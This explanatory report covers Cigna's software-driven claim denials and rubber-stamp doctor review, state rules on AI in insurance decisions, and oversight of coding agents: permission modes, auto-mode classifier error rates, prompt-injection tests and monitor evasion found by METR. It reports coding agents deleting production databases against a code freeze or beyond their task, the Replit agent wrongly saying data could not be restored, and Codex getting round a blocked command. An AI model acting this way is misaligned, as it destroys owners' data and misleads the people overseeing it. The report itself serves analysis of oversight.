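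In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary but denied wrongdoing. One of the three remaining plaintiffs left the case on 12 August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. Only Dababneh still has a claim under California law. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, the two sides reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask for class-action status by 29 October and that the written arguments on it finish in March 2027. The California court had not decided by then whether Cigna's doctors really reviewed the claims. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

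### Laws on who may refuse

The plaintiffs' claim under California law rests on a rule that only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may deny a request as medically unnecessary. The rule doesn't specify how carefully they must decide. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), in force since January 2025, adds requirements for insurers that use software in these decisions.

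According to the law firm Proskauer (2024), SB 1120 requires a tool to take account of the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, and forbids it to rely "solely on a group dataset". A physician or other professional, not the tool, must determine medical necessity after considering the patient's history and the treating provider's recommendation. Yoo and Harned write in *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* that the law appears to cover reviews both before and after treatment, which would include the kind PxDx performs. BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, summarises the law as covering any "artificial intelligence or software tool", so Cigna could not escape it by denying that PxDx is AI.

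SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case and no limit on a doctor's caseload, though it does require insurers to open their tools to audits. California also requires insurers to give reasons for a denial, but an insurer could print the same reasons on thousands of letters.

Other states put the duty in different places:

- **Maryland** requires insurers' doctors to be objective and flexible when they assess a case under an employer's group plan. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply.
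- **Arizona**, under House Bill 2175, in force since mid-2026, requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from elsewhere.
- **Texas**, under Senate Bill 815 of 2025, bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make such a denial, even in part.
- **Washington** also restricts health insurers through Senate Bill 5395, which Paubox, a healthcare email company, groups with California's efforts to protect clinical judgment from AI.

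Arizona's wording comes closest to describing a real review, but neither Arizona nor Texas sets a minimum time or a maximum caseload.

Before a Medicare Advantage plan (private insurance that Medicare pays for) refuses care as medically unnecessary, federal rules require a physician or other professional with suitable expertise to review the decision. Since 2024, plans have had to consider the patient's history, the treating physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Medicare's guidance allows software to assist with this individual assessment but not replace it.

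These rules also set no minimum time for a doctor's review, though since January 2026 plans have had at most seven days to answer an ordinary request to approve treatment in advance. Plans must give a specific reason for each refusal and publish yearly figures on how many requests they deny and how many they approve after an appeal. They must also publish the average time from request to decision, but that includes time spent waiting in a queue, so a request that waits three days and gets two seconds of a doctor's attention counts as three days.

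### Telling a review from a signature

To check whether doctors are deciding anything, a regulator could begin with the time they spend on each case. A very short time is strong evidence that the doctor didn't review the case, since no one can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, but a long time proves much less because a doctor can leave a file open while answering email. Averages can also mislead when a doctor spends ten minutes on one difficult claim and signs 500 others at once. Software records of which documents the doctor opened, and for how long, would be more useful.

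Caseload is a cruder version of the same measure. ProPublica reports that testimony in a case involving the insurer Aetna showed that one medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year. That allows about 12 minutes per case in a 2,000-hour working year. Cigna's busiest reviewer denied roughly 60,000 cases in one month.

It is harder to find out how often doctors disagree with the software. Cigna's 94% is the share of claims paid automatically, and it doesn't show how often a doctor reviews a flagged claim and decides to pay it. That rate could be informative if Cigna published it, because its doctors handle so many claims. If only one in 1,000 flags were wrong, a doctor with 121,000 flagged claims should find about 121 to overturn, and a doctor who overturned none would need to explain why.

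A low rate of disagreement could mean that the software applies Cigna's policy correctly, and Cigna would say that it does. The rate also doesn't show whether the policy is too strict. Comparing doctors helps when only a few of them approve everything, but not when all of them do.

An appeal provides a second review, and a high reversal rate suggests that the first review missed something. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If that held for the 300,000 denials, about 285,000 would never have had a second review. People who appeal may also have stronger cases than those who pay the bill, and a reversal may depend on records that the first doctor never had. Some errors don't appear in the appeal figures because the doctor's office resubmits the bill with a new code and Cigna pays. An insurer's own appeals process can also repeat the first mistake, as it did in van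 Terheyden's case.

The reviewers' incentives can explain the other numbers. Medical directors at Cigna received monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Rucker and Armstrong, in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, quote Day's summary of how to hit her targets: "Deny, deny, deny". Managed Healthcare Executive reports her claim that speed affected raises and bonuses, and Cigna's reply that it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. Cigna also says that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims and that the savings go to its clients. Both could be partly right, because a doctor who gets no bonus for denying claims still has a reason to deny them if denying is quicker.

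Pay rules for individual doctors can also fail to address pressure on the company that employs them. EviCore, which reviews requests on behalf of insurers, tells them it can return three dollars for every dollar they spend, according to ProPublica. A doctor there could be on a fixed salary and still know that the company's customers are paying for savings. HealthLeaders reports that the US Labor Department has been investigating how insurers supervise doctors who repeatedly deny mental health coverage, including whether the doctors review cases in a "fair and dispassionate" way.

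A regulator could have outside doctors decide a random sample of signed denials again with the full medical records, rather than rely on appeals. At four minutes each, 1,000 cases would take about 67 hours, less than the 100 hours that Cigna's doctors apparently spent on all 300,000. The sample would show how many denials were wrong, including those that patients never challenged. The regulator would also need to see what was on the original doctors' screens to find out whether they could have known a denial was wrong.

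## Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents write, run and test software, and they can pause before an action to ask for permission. This puts programmers in a position much like that of Cigna's doctors, with a queue of requests and an easy way to approve each one. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The queue can be long, since Anthropic found in a study of about 400,000 sessions that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

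Anthropic concluded that many users were clicking without reading, and in August 2026 it began having an automated reviewer judge risky actions by default. The 97% figure is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, though Anthropic may well be right.

### What triggers a prompt

Suppose a programmer at the refund shop asks Claude Code to find out why some customers get paid twice. The agent searches the shop's code, edits a file, runs the tests, downloads a missing software package and uploads the corrected code to the shop's shared code repository. It does much of this through shell commands, typed instructions to the operating system. A single command can run a test, delete a folder or send a file to a stranger.

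Anthropic's current documentation describes six permission modes for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent can search the project's files without asking, but it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. The programmer would see prompts for the edit, the tests, the download and the upload. She can approve the command, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again. In recent versions, a prompt for a shell command can also offer to approve it and switch to auto mode, so a programmer tired of prompts can turn most of them off while answering one.

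| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files; commands that only read | The user decides |
| Accept edits | Also edits, moves and deletions inside the project folder | The user decides |
| Plan | Reading and exploring | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading; edits inside the project folder | An automated reviewer decides |
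| Don't ask | Reading, and anything approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few, such as deleting the user's home folder, still need approval |

The table leaves out some exceptions. For example, Claude Code gives extra protection to its own settings files, because an agent that could edit them freely could loosen its own restrictions.

If the agent tries to delete the user's home folder while Claude Code is in auto mode, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers. After three unanswered prompts of this kind, it refuses further attempts immediately. IMDA also recommends refusing by default when no reviewer is available.

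OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has comparable settings with different names. Anthropic compares its auto mode with Codex's Auto-review mode, and its bypass mode with Codex's Full Access mode. The names matter when a company writes one policy for both products, because a rule against "bypass permissions" doesn't obviously forbid "Full Access".

### What standing permissions change

A user can also write rules that allow an action, forbid it or always require a prompt. The programmer might write a narrow rule that allows the one command that runs the shop's tests. She might also allow any command that starts with "python". That rule is broader than it looks, because it lets the agent run any program it writes in the Python programming language, including one that empties the customer database.

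Standing permissions can outlast the reason for granting them. According to Claude Code Playbook's *Permission Modes*, a third-party guide, choosing "don't ask again" for file edits lasts only until the session ends, but for shell commands the choice is saved for that project folder. An approval given during testing may therefore still apply months later, when the same folder holds the settings for the live payment system.

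Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It adds that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language, which is nearly the same in practice. Almost everybody who wrote a rule therefore allows nearly any command if those are percentages of all users, or about half do if they are percentages of rule-writers. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

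A company could thus tell a pollster that its coding agent asks before running commands, even though many of its programmers have turned off most of the prompts. Auto mode partly addresses this by suspending the broadest rules, so that the automated reviewer sees the commands those rules would have allowed. But Claude Code restores the rules when the user leaves auto mode. A programmer who switches to Manual mode to be more careful gets her "python" rule back, and the agent's Python programs then run without a prompt or an automated review.

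The default matters too, because many people never change it. From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. By late November, the documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan, except for organisations using Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Hightower (2026), who writes about engineering with AI, warned that a company control worded as "the developer approves each action" expired on the day the default changed.

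That is true only of companies that relied on the default. An administrator can make every session start in Manual mode and disable both auto mode and bypass mode for everyone. A company that had done this in July would have seen no change in August, but one that had only written the rule in its staff handbook would have needed someone to read Anthropic's announcement.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

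Anthropic has published two approval rates for permission prompts, 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) and 97% in the August announcement. Neither source gives the number of prompts or the period covered, so the difference doesn't show that users became less careful. Different people may have been using the tool, or the prompts may have covered different commands.

Whether either rate is too high depends on how many requests deserved a refusal. Let *d* be the share that did, *c* the share of those that users catch, and *f* the share of acceptable requests that they refuse anyway. Then

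rejection rate = *dc* + (1 − *d*)*f*.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well users catch bad requests. A 3% rejection rate could come from a perfect reviewer when 3% of requests are bad, or from a poor reviewer who catches three in ten bad requests when 10% are bad. It could also come from users who never see a bad request and reject 3% of good ones because they would rather run a different test.

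Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but 3% of requests for single actions. Anthropic's best argument that users are inattentive is that this gap suggests they read plans more closely, but the same level of attention could produce both figures. A plan gives users more to disagree with. If a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each step, she would reject a 16-step plan 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Rejecting a plan is also the ordinary way to ask for changes, since the option reads "No, keep planning".

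Standing permissions, however, make the 97% figure a little more worrying. They mostly remove requests that a user has come to regard as routine, so the remaining requests should be somewhat riskier than average, and a careful user should refuse more of them.

Anthropic could learn much more from data it may already have. If users refuse dangerous commands far more often than routine ones, they are reading at least some of the commands. Decision times for commands of different lengths would help, because a careful reader needs longer for a long command. So would data on how often people undo something they approved. Planted errors give the most direct evidence, and in Anthropic's experiment of this kind, 86% of paid testers let a dangerous command through.

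### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of real Claude Code sessions to compare newer and more experienced users who signed up after 19 September 2025, when Manual mode was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

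Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. In Baum and Laux's terms, people seem to begin with a gate and move to a switch. Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent, and argues that oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters rather than approving everything.

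The pattern fits that account, but other explanations are possible. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the tool probably left before their 750th session, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Users who approve each action also have less need to interrupt, because they can object at the next prompt.

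In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Other users stopped the agent because they had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some corrections surely prevented damage, but most of these users seem to have been steering the work rather than guarding against harm.

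The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so most turns are short enough to watch. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few programmers will watch for that long, so they can interrupt those turns only if they happen to check on them.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and researchers' checks showed that it sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when they did not, so the 73% is an upper limit. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex.

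Based on these records, Anthropic advises lawmakers against requiring a person to approve every action, because such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The records show that experienced users prefer other ways of supervising, but they don't show that those users' agents did less damage, which is what a lawmaker would need to know. Anthropic also sells the agent, and fewer interruptions make it more attractive to buyers.

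### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files and websites an agent's commands can reach. It is separate from the permission mode, which determines whether the agent must ask before it runs a command. If the programmer gives the agent a copy of the refund code, some invented customers and no internet connection, she has little reason to approve each command, because at worst the agent will ruin the copy.

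A sandbox applies the same restrictions to every command, whether or not anyone is paying attention. Unlike a human or automated reviewer, it works without identifying which commands are dangerous. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only inside such isolation.

A sandbox takes work to set up. According to Anthropic, each new capability needs its own configuration, and work that requires the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. The shop's agent, for instance, needs the internet to download its missing package. To handle this, Claude Code has the agent name the websites a command needs. In auto mode, the automated reviewer judges those names together with the command, and approval gives only that command access to the sites.

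A sandboxed command can still delete the folder the agent is working in, so the programmer needs a copy elsewhere. By default, Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and a user who has granted broad permissions may not see a prompt when it does. A stricter setting turns these retries off.

A sandbox also doesn't ensure that the code is good, so somebody still has to validate the output. If the agent stops the double refunds by blocking all refunds, every test in the sandbox may pass, and the damage starts when the shop installs the new version. Sandboxing suits programming because much of the work can happen on a copy. It would do little for the shop's refund agent, whose job is to move real money.

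### Automated reviewers

Claude Code's auto mode began as a research preview on 24 March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). It replaces most permission prompts with checks by a second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then lets the agent read files and edit the project without review, since the programmer can inspect those edits later. The classifier checks most other actions, including most shell commands, before they run.

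The classifier works in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it examines the same material again and reasons about it before making a final decision. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. Anthropic also removes the contents of files and web pages, which a separate check scans for prompt injections before the agent reads them.

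This gives the classifier some of the independence that a human reviewer needs, but it also limits what the classifier can check. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it.

The classifier's main task is to compare each action with what the user asked for. A request to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise the agent to delete branches that colleagues share. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The user therefore handles escalations and does not review most actions.

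Anthropic has published error rates from several tests. For one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks and inserted them into records of real coding work.

| Test | Sample | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
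| Dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% missed |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before Anthropic's fixes | Not given | 12% missed |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after the fixes | Not given | 7% missed |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from real sessions. The classifier missed about nine of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could easily be between 9% and 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so nobody knows how well the classifier would catch overreach that everyone overlooked.

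In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A person could misread a colleague's vague request in the same way, but the programmer who made the request knows what she meant.

The second stage makes the system usable by reducing the number of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 850 to 40 in every 10,000. It also makes the system less strict, since the classifier would miss only 6.6% of real cases of overreach without it. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions, though a hospital or a bank might prefer the opposite.

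Even at a rate of 0.4%, false alarms can outnumber correct blocks. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier misses 17% of those, then out of 100,000 actions it correctly blocks 83 and wrongly blocks about 400. The false alarms do little harm, because the agent usually has to retry only once after each, but they make the number of blocks a poor measure of success. Anthropic cites the software company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would also have about a 10% chance of including a block.

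For its August announcement, Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. If its systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the overall rate of such harm would be slightly higher in auto mode (0.072% against 0.063%). People may also keep manual approval for work on live systems, where mistakes do more damage.

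In another test, which Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran each of 72 prompt injection attacks ten times on every model. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.8% succeeded in Codex's Auto-review mode and 19% in Full Access mode.

Zero successes in 720 attempts would put the true success rate below about 0.4% if the attempts were independent, but the ten tries at each attack are not. Counting each attack only once raises the limit to about 4%. The test also shows little about auto mode, because the Claude models resisted all but 0.09% of attacks without a reviewer. Codex's figures suggest a larger benefit from automated review, though many attacks still got through. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison may already have been out of date.

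The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic measured the 17%, and it now normally runs on Sonnet 5. Anthropic still warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, an effect on oversight that the error rates don't capture. In Anthropic's February study, the agent asked such questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Those questions let users correct a misunderstanding before the agent acted on it. The classifier can block a dangerous command, but it won't detect that the agent is building the wrong thing.

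### Use inside AI companies

AI companies use coding agents heavily and have moved away from having people approve each action. Auto mode is the default for all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code. Anthropic describes a session in which the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended colleagues' training runs. Auto mode's classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic's log of earlier incidents includes some that nobody stopped in time, such as deleted branches. Agents at other companies have destroyed live databases.

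EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that AI generated 75% of new code at Google by April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers had to approve it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it.

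The 88% measures whether a human steered or contributed to the change, not whether one approved it. Some of those changes may have been reviewed carelessly or not at all, since a programmer who describes a bug and lets the agent fix it has steered the change even without reading the result. The other 12% may still have had a human reviewer, because a programmer can read every line of a change that an agent started and finished by itself.

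OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own agents. Activation probes first look for warning signs in a model's internal activity. A model-based reviewer comes next, followed by an investigating agent, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. This is human-on-the-loop oversight, with software doing most of the monitoring. OpenAI also uses sandboxes for models still in research, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

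Such a system lets a few people supervise far more activity than they could read. But they mostly see what the software passes on to them, so when the early checks fail, they have nothing to respond to. OpenAI looks for such failures by auditing ordinary traffic and testing the system on past incidents and simulated attacks. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in October 2026 that two researchers with deep access had spent three weeks testing the version OpenAI was using in July and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When they began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

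## Production databases deleted by coding agents

A production database holds the live data that a business runs on. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, coding agents deleted one, or part of the live system around it, while working on something else. Having a human in the loop, a common answer to such incidents, would probably have prevented the best-known one, at Replit. In another case, however, the owner saw the command before it ran and allowed it.

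### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies. He spent nine days building an app for it with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language descriptions. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but on 18 July he reported that it had deleted the app's live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly as many companies.

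The agent needed no special access to do this, because Replit then used a single database for both development and live data, which Lemkin hadn't realised. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the project's written rules required the agent to show every proposed change and get explicit permission before making it. When the database appeared to be empty, the agent ran a command that usually updates a database to match the program's latest design. No approval gate blocked the command, and Lemkin seems to have discovered the loss when he returned to the project, so he had no chance to intervene.

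The agent then told him that he could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature and had found by 19 July that it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent also said that it had deleted the database because it "panicked", but that explanation deserves little more trust than its advice on recovery.

The popular claim that Lemkin gave eleven warnings in capital letters about the freeze is also doubtful. SaaStr makes this claim, but The Register connects the warnings to a different fault, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people.

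Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Within 72 hours he announced separate development and production databases, easier restoration and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now says in its documentation that the agent can read a copy of the production data but cannot modify the production database. When the user publishes a new version of the app, Replit flags database changes that could remove data and applies them only after the user approves.

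### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of how the company's live database was deleted. On Friday 24 April, an agent in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when a login failed. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It assumed the volume belonged only to the test environment, but the volume held the live database.

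The agent deleted it using an access token (a kind of password for software) that it had found in an unrelated file. Jer Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. Railway's programming interface deleted volumes as soon as it received a request, without asking for confirmation, so a person watching would have had no way to cancel the deletion. Crane says it took nine seconds. He doesn't say whether Cursor itself was set to ask before running commands.

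Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. The volume's backups had apparently been deleted with it, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower types and says that this token had the widest access, though he concedes that the company didn't make the choice obvious. He also says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable.

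Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or from Anthropic, whose model the agent used. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could cancel them, and Railway has now added the same delay to its API.

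### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Much less is certain about the incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a system in mid-December 2025, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The Financial Times cited people familiar with the matter.

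Amazon blames "user error" and a misconfigured role whose permissions were too broad. It says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one region, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It also says its database services were unaffected, so this incident doesn't belong on a list of deleted databases, although it often appears on one. The Financial Times reported a second incident, but Amazon denies that it affected AWS, and there is too little evidence to include it here.

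The two accounts of the December incident are compatible. Broad permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon argues, correctly, that the same thing could happen with any tool or with manual work, but that leaves open whether an engineer would have made the same choice.

The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorisation by default. In that statement, Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro did so this time, how long anyone had to object or how engineers restored the service. Amazon now requires a colleague's review for access to live systems, which suggests that it didn't before the incident.

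### Three different failures

Deletions of production databases by coding agents can involve an ignored instruction, a missing approval gate or excessive permissions, each of which needs a different fix. People often describe such incidents as an agent going rogue, which conflates these problems.

Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction, so the database would have accepted the agent's command regardless. SaaStr complains that Replit's new planning mode still doesn't truly enforce a freeze. The Register reports that the agent broke another freeze on 20 July, seconds after Lemkin posted that nobody could enforce one.

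Instructions can also fail because they don't cover the case. After the deletion, the PocketOS agent quoted a rule that forbids destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user requests them. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command. The agent clearly acted against the rule's purpose, but whoever wrote the rule had not foreseen this action.

An approval gate can protect data only if the software has one and the user leaves it on. Railway's programming interface had no gate for deletions, so a request went through whether it came from a person, a script or an agent. Even if a company set its coding agent to ask for approval before every action, the interface itself would still delete data without requiring approval.

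All these incidents involved excessive permissions. That is partly true by definition, since an agent can't delete live data it can't reach, but none of these agents needed the access it used. Lemkin's agent wasn't supposed to change anything, and the PocketOS agent was working on a test system with a token meant for web addresses. Amazon says its engineer's permissions were too broad.

### Would a person have prevented the losses?

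If the software had held the command for approval, Lemkin would very probably have prevented the deletion at Replit. He would have seen a request to change something during a freeze, and could have refused it without understanding what the command did. A week earlier, when he was building quickly and happily, the same request might have looked routine.

An approval gate would have given Crane a good chance of stopping the deletion at PocketOS. The task didn't call for deleting anything, so the word "delete" should have alarmed him. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers and didn't label it as production. People can make this mistake without an agent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway customer describes deleting the wrong volume through the same interface on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. Crane wants confirmations that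 an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner or a request to type the volume's name. Including the name would help more than adding another click.

The Kiro case doesn't show whether requiring human approval prevents such incidents. If Kiro asked for approval and the engineer agreed, the interruption happened despite a human in the loop. If someone had turned off the approval prompt, a mandatory one might have helped. A second reviewer may catch what the first misses, but only by reading the change. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer says that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

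*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which Alexey Grigorev wrote under the name alexeyondata, describes the clearest counterexample. On 26 February 2026, Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud systems and keeps a file recording which ones it manages. He had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began creating duplicates of existing systems. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

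While the agent was working, Grigorev copied the old file across. The agent unpacked it, so Terraform's record now listed the live platform. The agent then proposed removing everything with a single "destroy" command. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it proceed. The command deleted two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups.

Grigorev had turned off permission prompts, but he was ready to approve the command, so a prompt would only have repeated the question. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says he agreed because he didn't know the file had changed. He could have learned this from a list of the systems the command was about to delete. He now reads each Terraform plan and runs the commands himself.

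Human judgment had also failed earlier that evening when, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he overruled Claude Code's advice to keep his new website separate from the course platform.

### Protections that don't depend on a reviewer

The table compares approval with four other measures. It leaves out Kiro because too little is known about what happened.

| Measure | Replit | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
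|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the command | Would probably have prevented it | Might have, especially if the request named the live database | Would not have, unless it listed what would go |
| Separate test and live systems | Would have prevented it | Existed, but the token worked in both | Would have prevented it |
| Narrow credentials | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it if the token could only manage web addresses | Would have prevented it |
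| Delayed deletion | Might not have covered emptied tables | Would have allowed a quick reversal | Would have allowed a quick reversal |
| Independent backups | Would have limited the loss | Would have limited the loss | Would have limited the loss |

Separating test and live systems only works if the credentials are separate too. PocketOS had a test environment, but its agent found a token that gave access beyond it. Replit's current design is stronger because the agent has no permission to write to the live database. Some risk remains when the user publishes a new version. For example, if the user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when Replit asks, Replit drops the column's data. Replit now asks for approval at only a few important moments, but somebody still has to read those requests carefully.

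Narrow credentials are harder to arrange than they sound. Railway's narrower tokens limit access to a workspace, a project or one environment within it. Crane's token was for managing the web addresses of PocketOS's services. If any of those services were live, even a narrower token might have needed access to the live environment and could perhaps still have deleted the volume. Crane is therefore right to ask for tokens limited by type of action, so that one for web addresses can't delete data anywhere.

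Blocking particular commands is weaker than removing access, because there are many ways to delete a file. Grigorev told Rootly about a post in which a user had blocked a deletion command and OpenAI's Codex wrote a short program that did the same thing, though this account is second-hand. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) blames database tools more than agents for database deletions. Madden's company, Prisma, makes one of these tools, which already refuses the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents. Prisma says this isn't enough. The company is promoting a new version that it says is safer, but it is right that the refusal works only if the tool recognises the agent.

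Delaying a deletion makes it reversible, provided that someone notices in time. Crane noticed within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been ample. A company that deletes an archive it opens once a year might not notice for months. The delay may also apply only to whole databases. Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days, but for deleted rows and tables, Replit's *Data recovery* describes restoring the live database to an earlier point in time.

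A backup is independent only if the action that destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. Neither Crane nor Grigorev had a recent independent backup. Luckily, their hosting companies recovered the data from copies that customers couldn't see, but customers can't count on that. Amazon took 24 hours to restore Grigorev's data. In a July 2026 case, an agent confused a live database with a test one, and the backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026).

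Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control and has software restore one every night to check that it works. Even a working backup lacks any data added after it was made. His automatic backups ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion came at about 11 p.m., so restoring the last one could lose 21 hours of students' work. Backups also don't prevent the outage, which PocketOS's customers noticed first.

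### Why these incidents give no failure rate

Nobody knows how many times agents had similar access and deleted nothing. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Those could be 188 failures in ten thousand tasks or in ten billion. Cyera sells security software for AI, but a count from a neutral source would also lack the total number of tasks.

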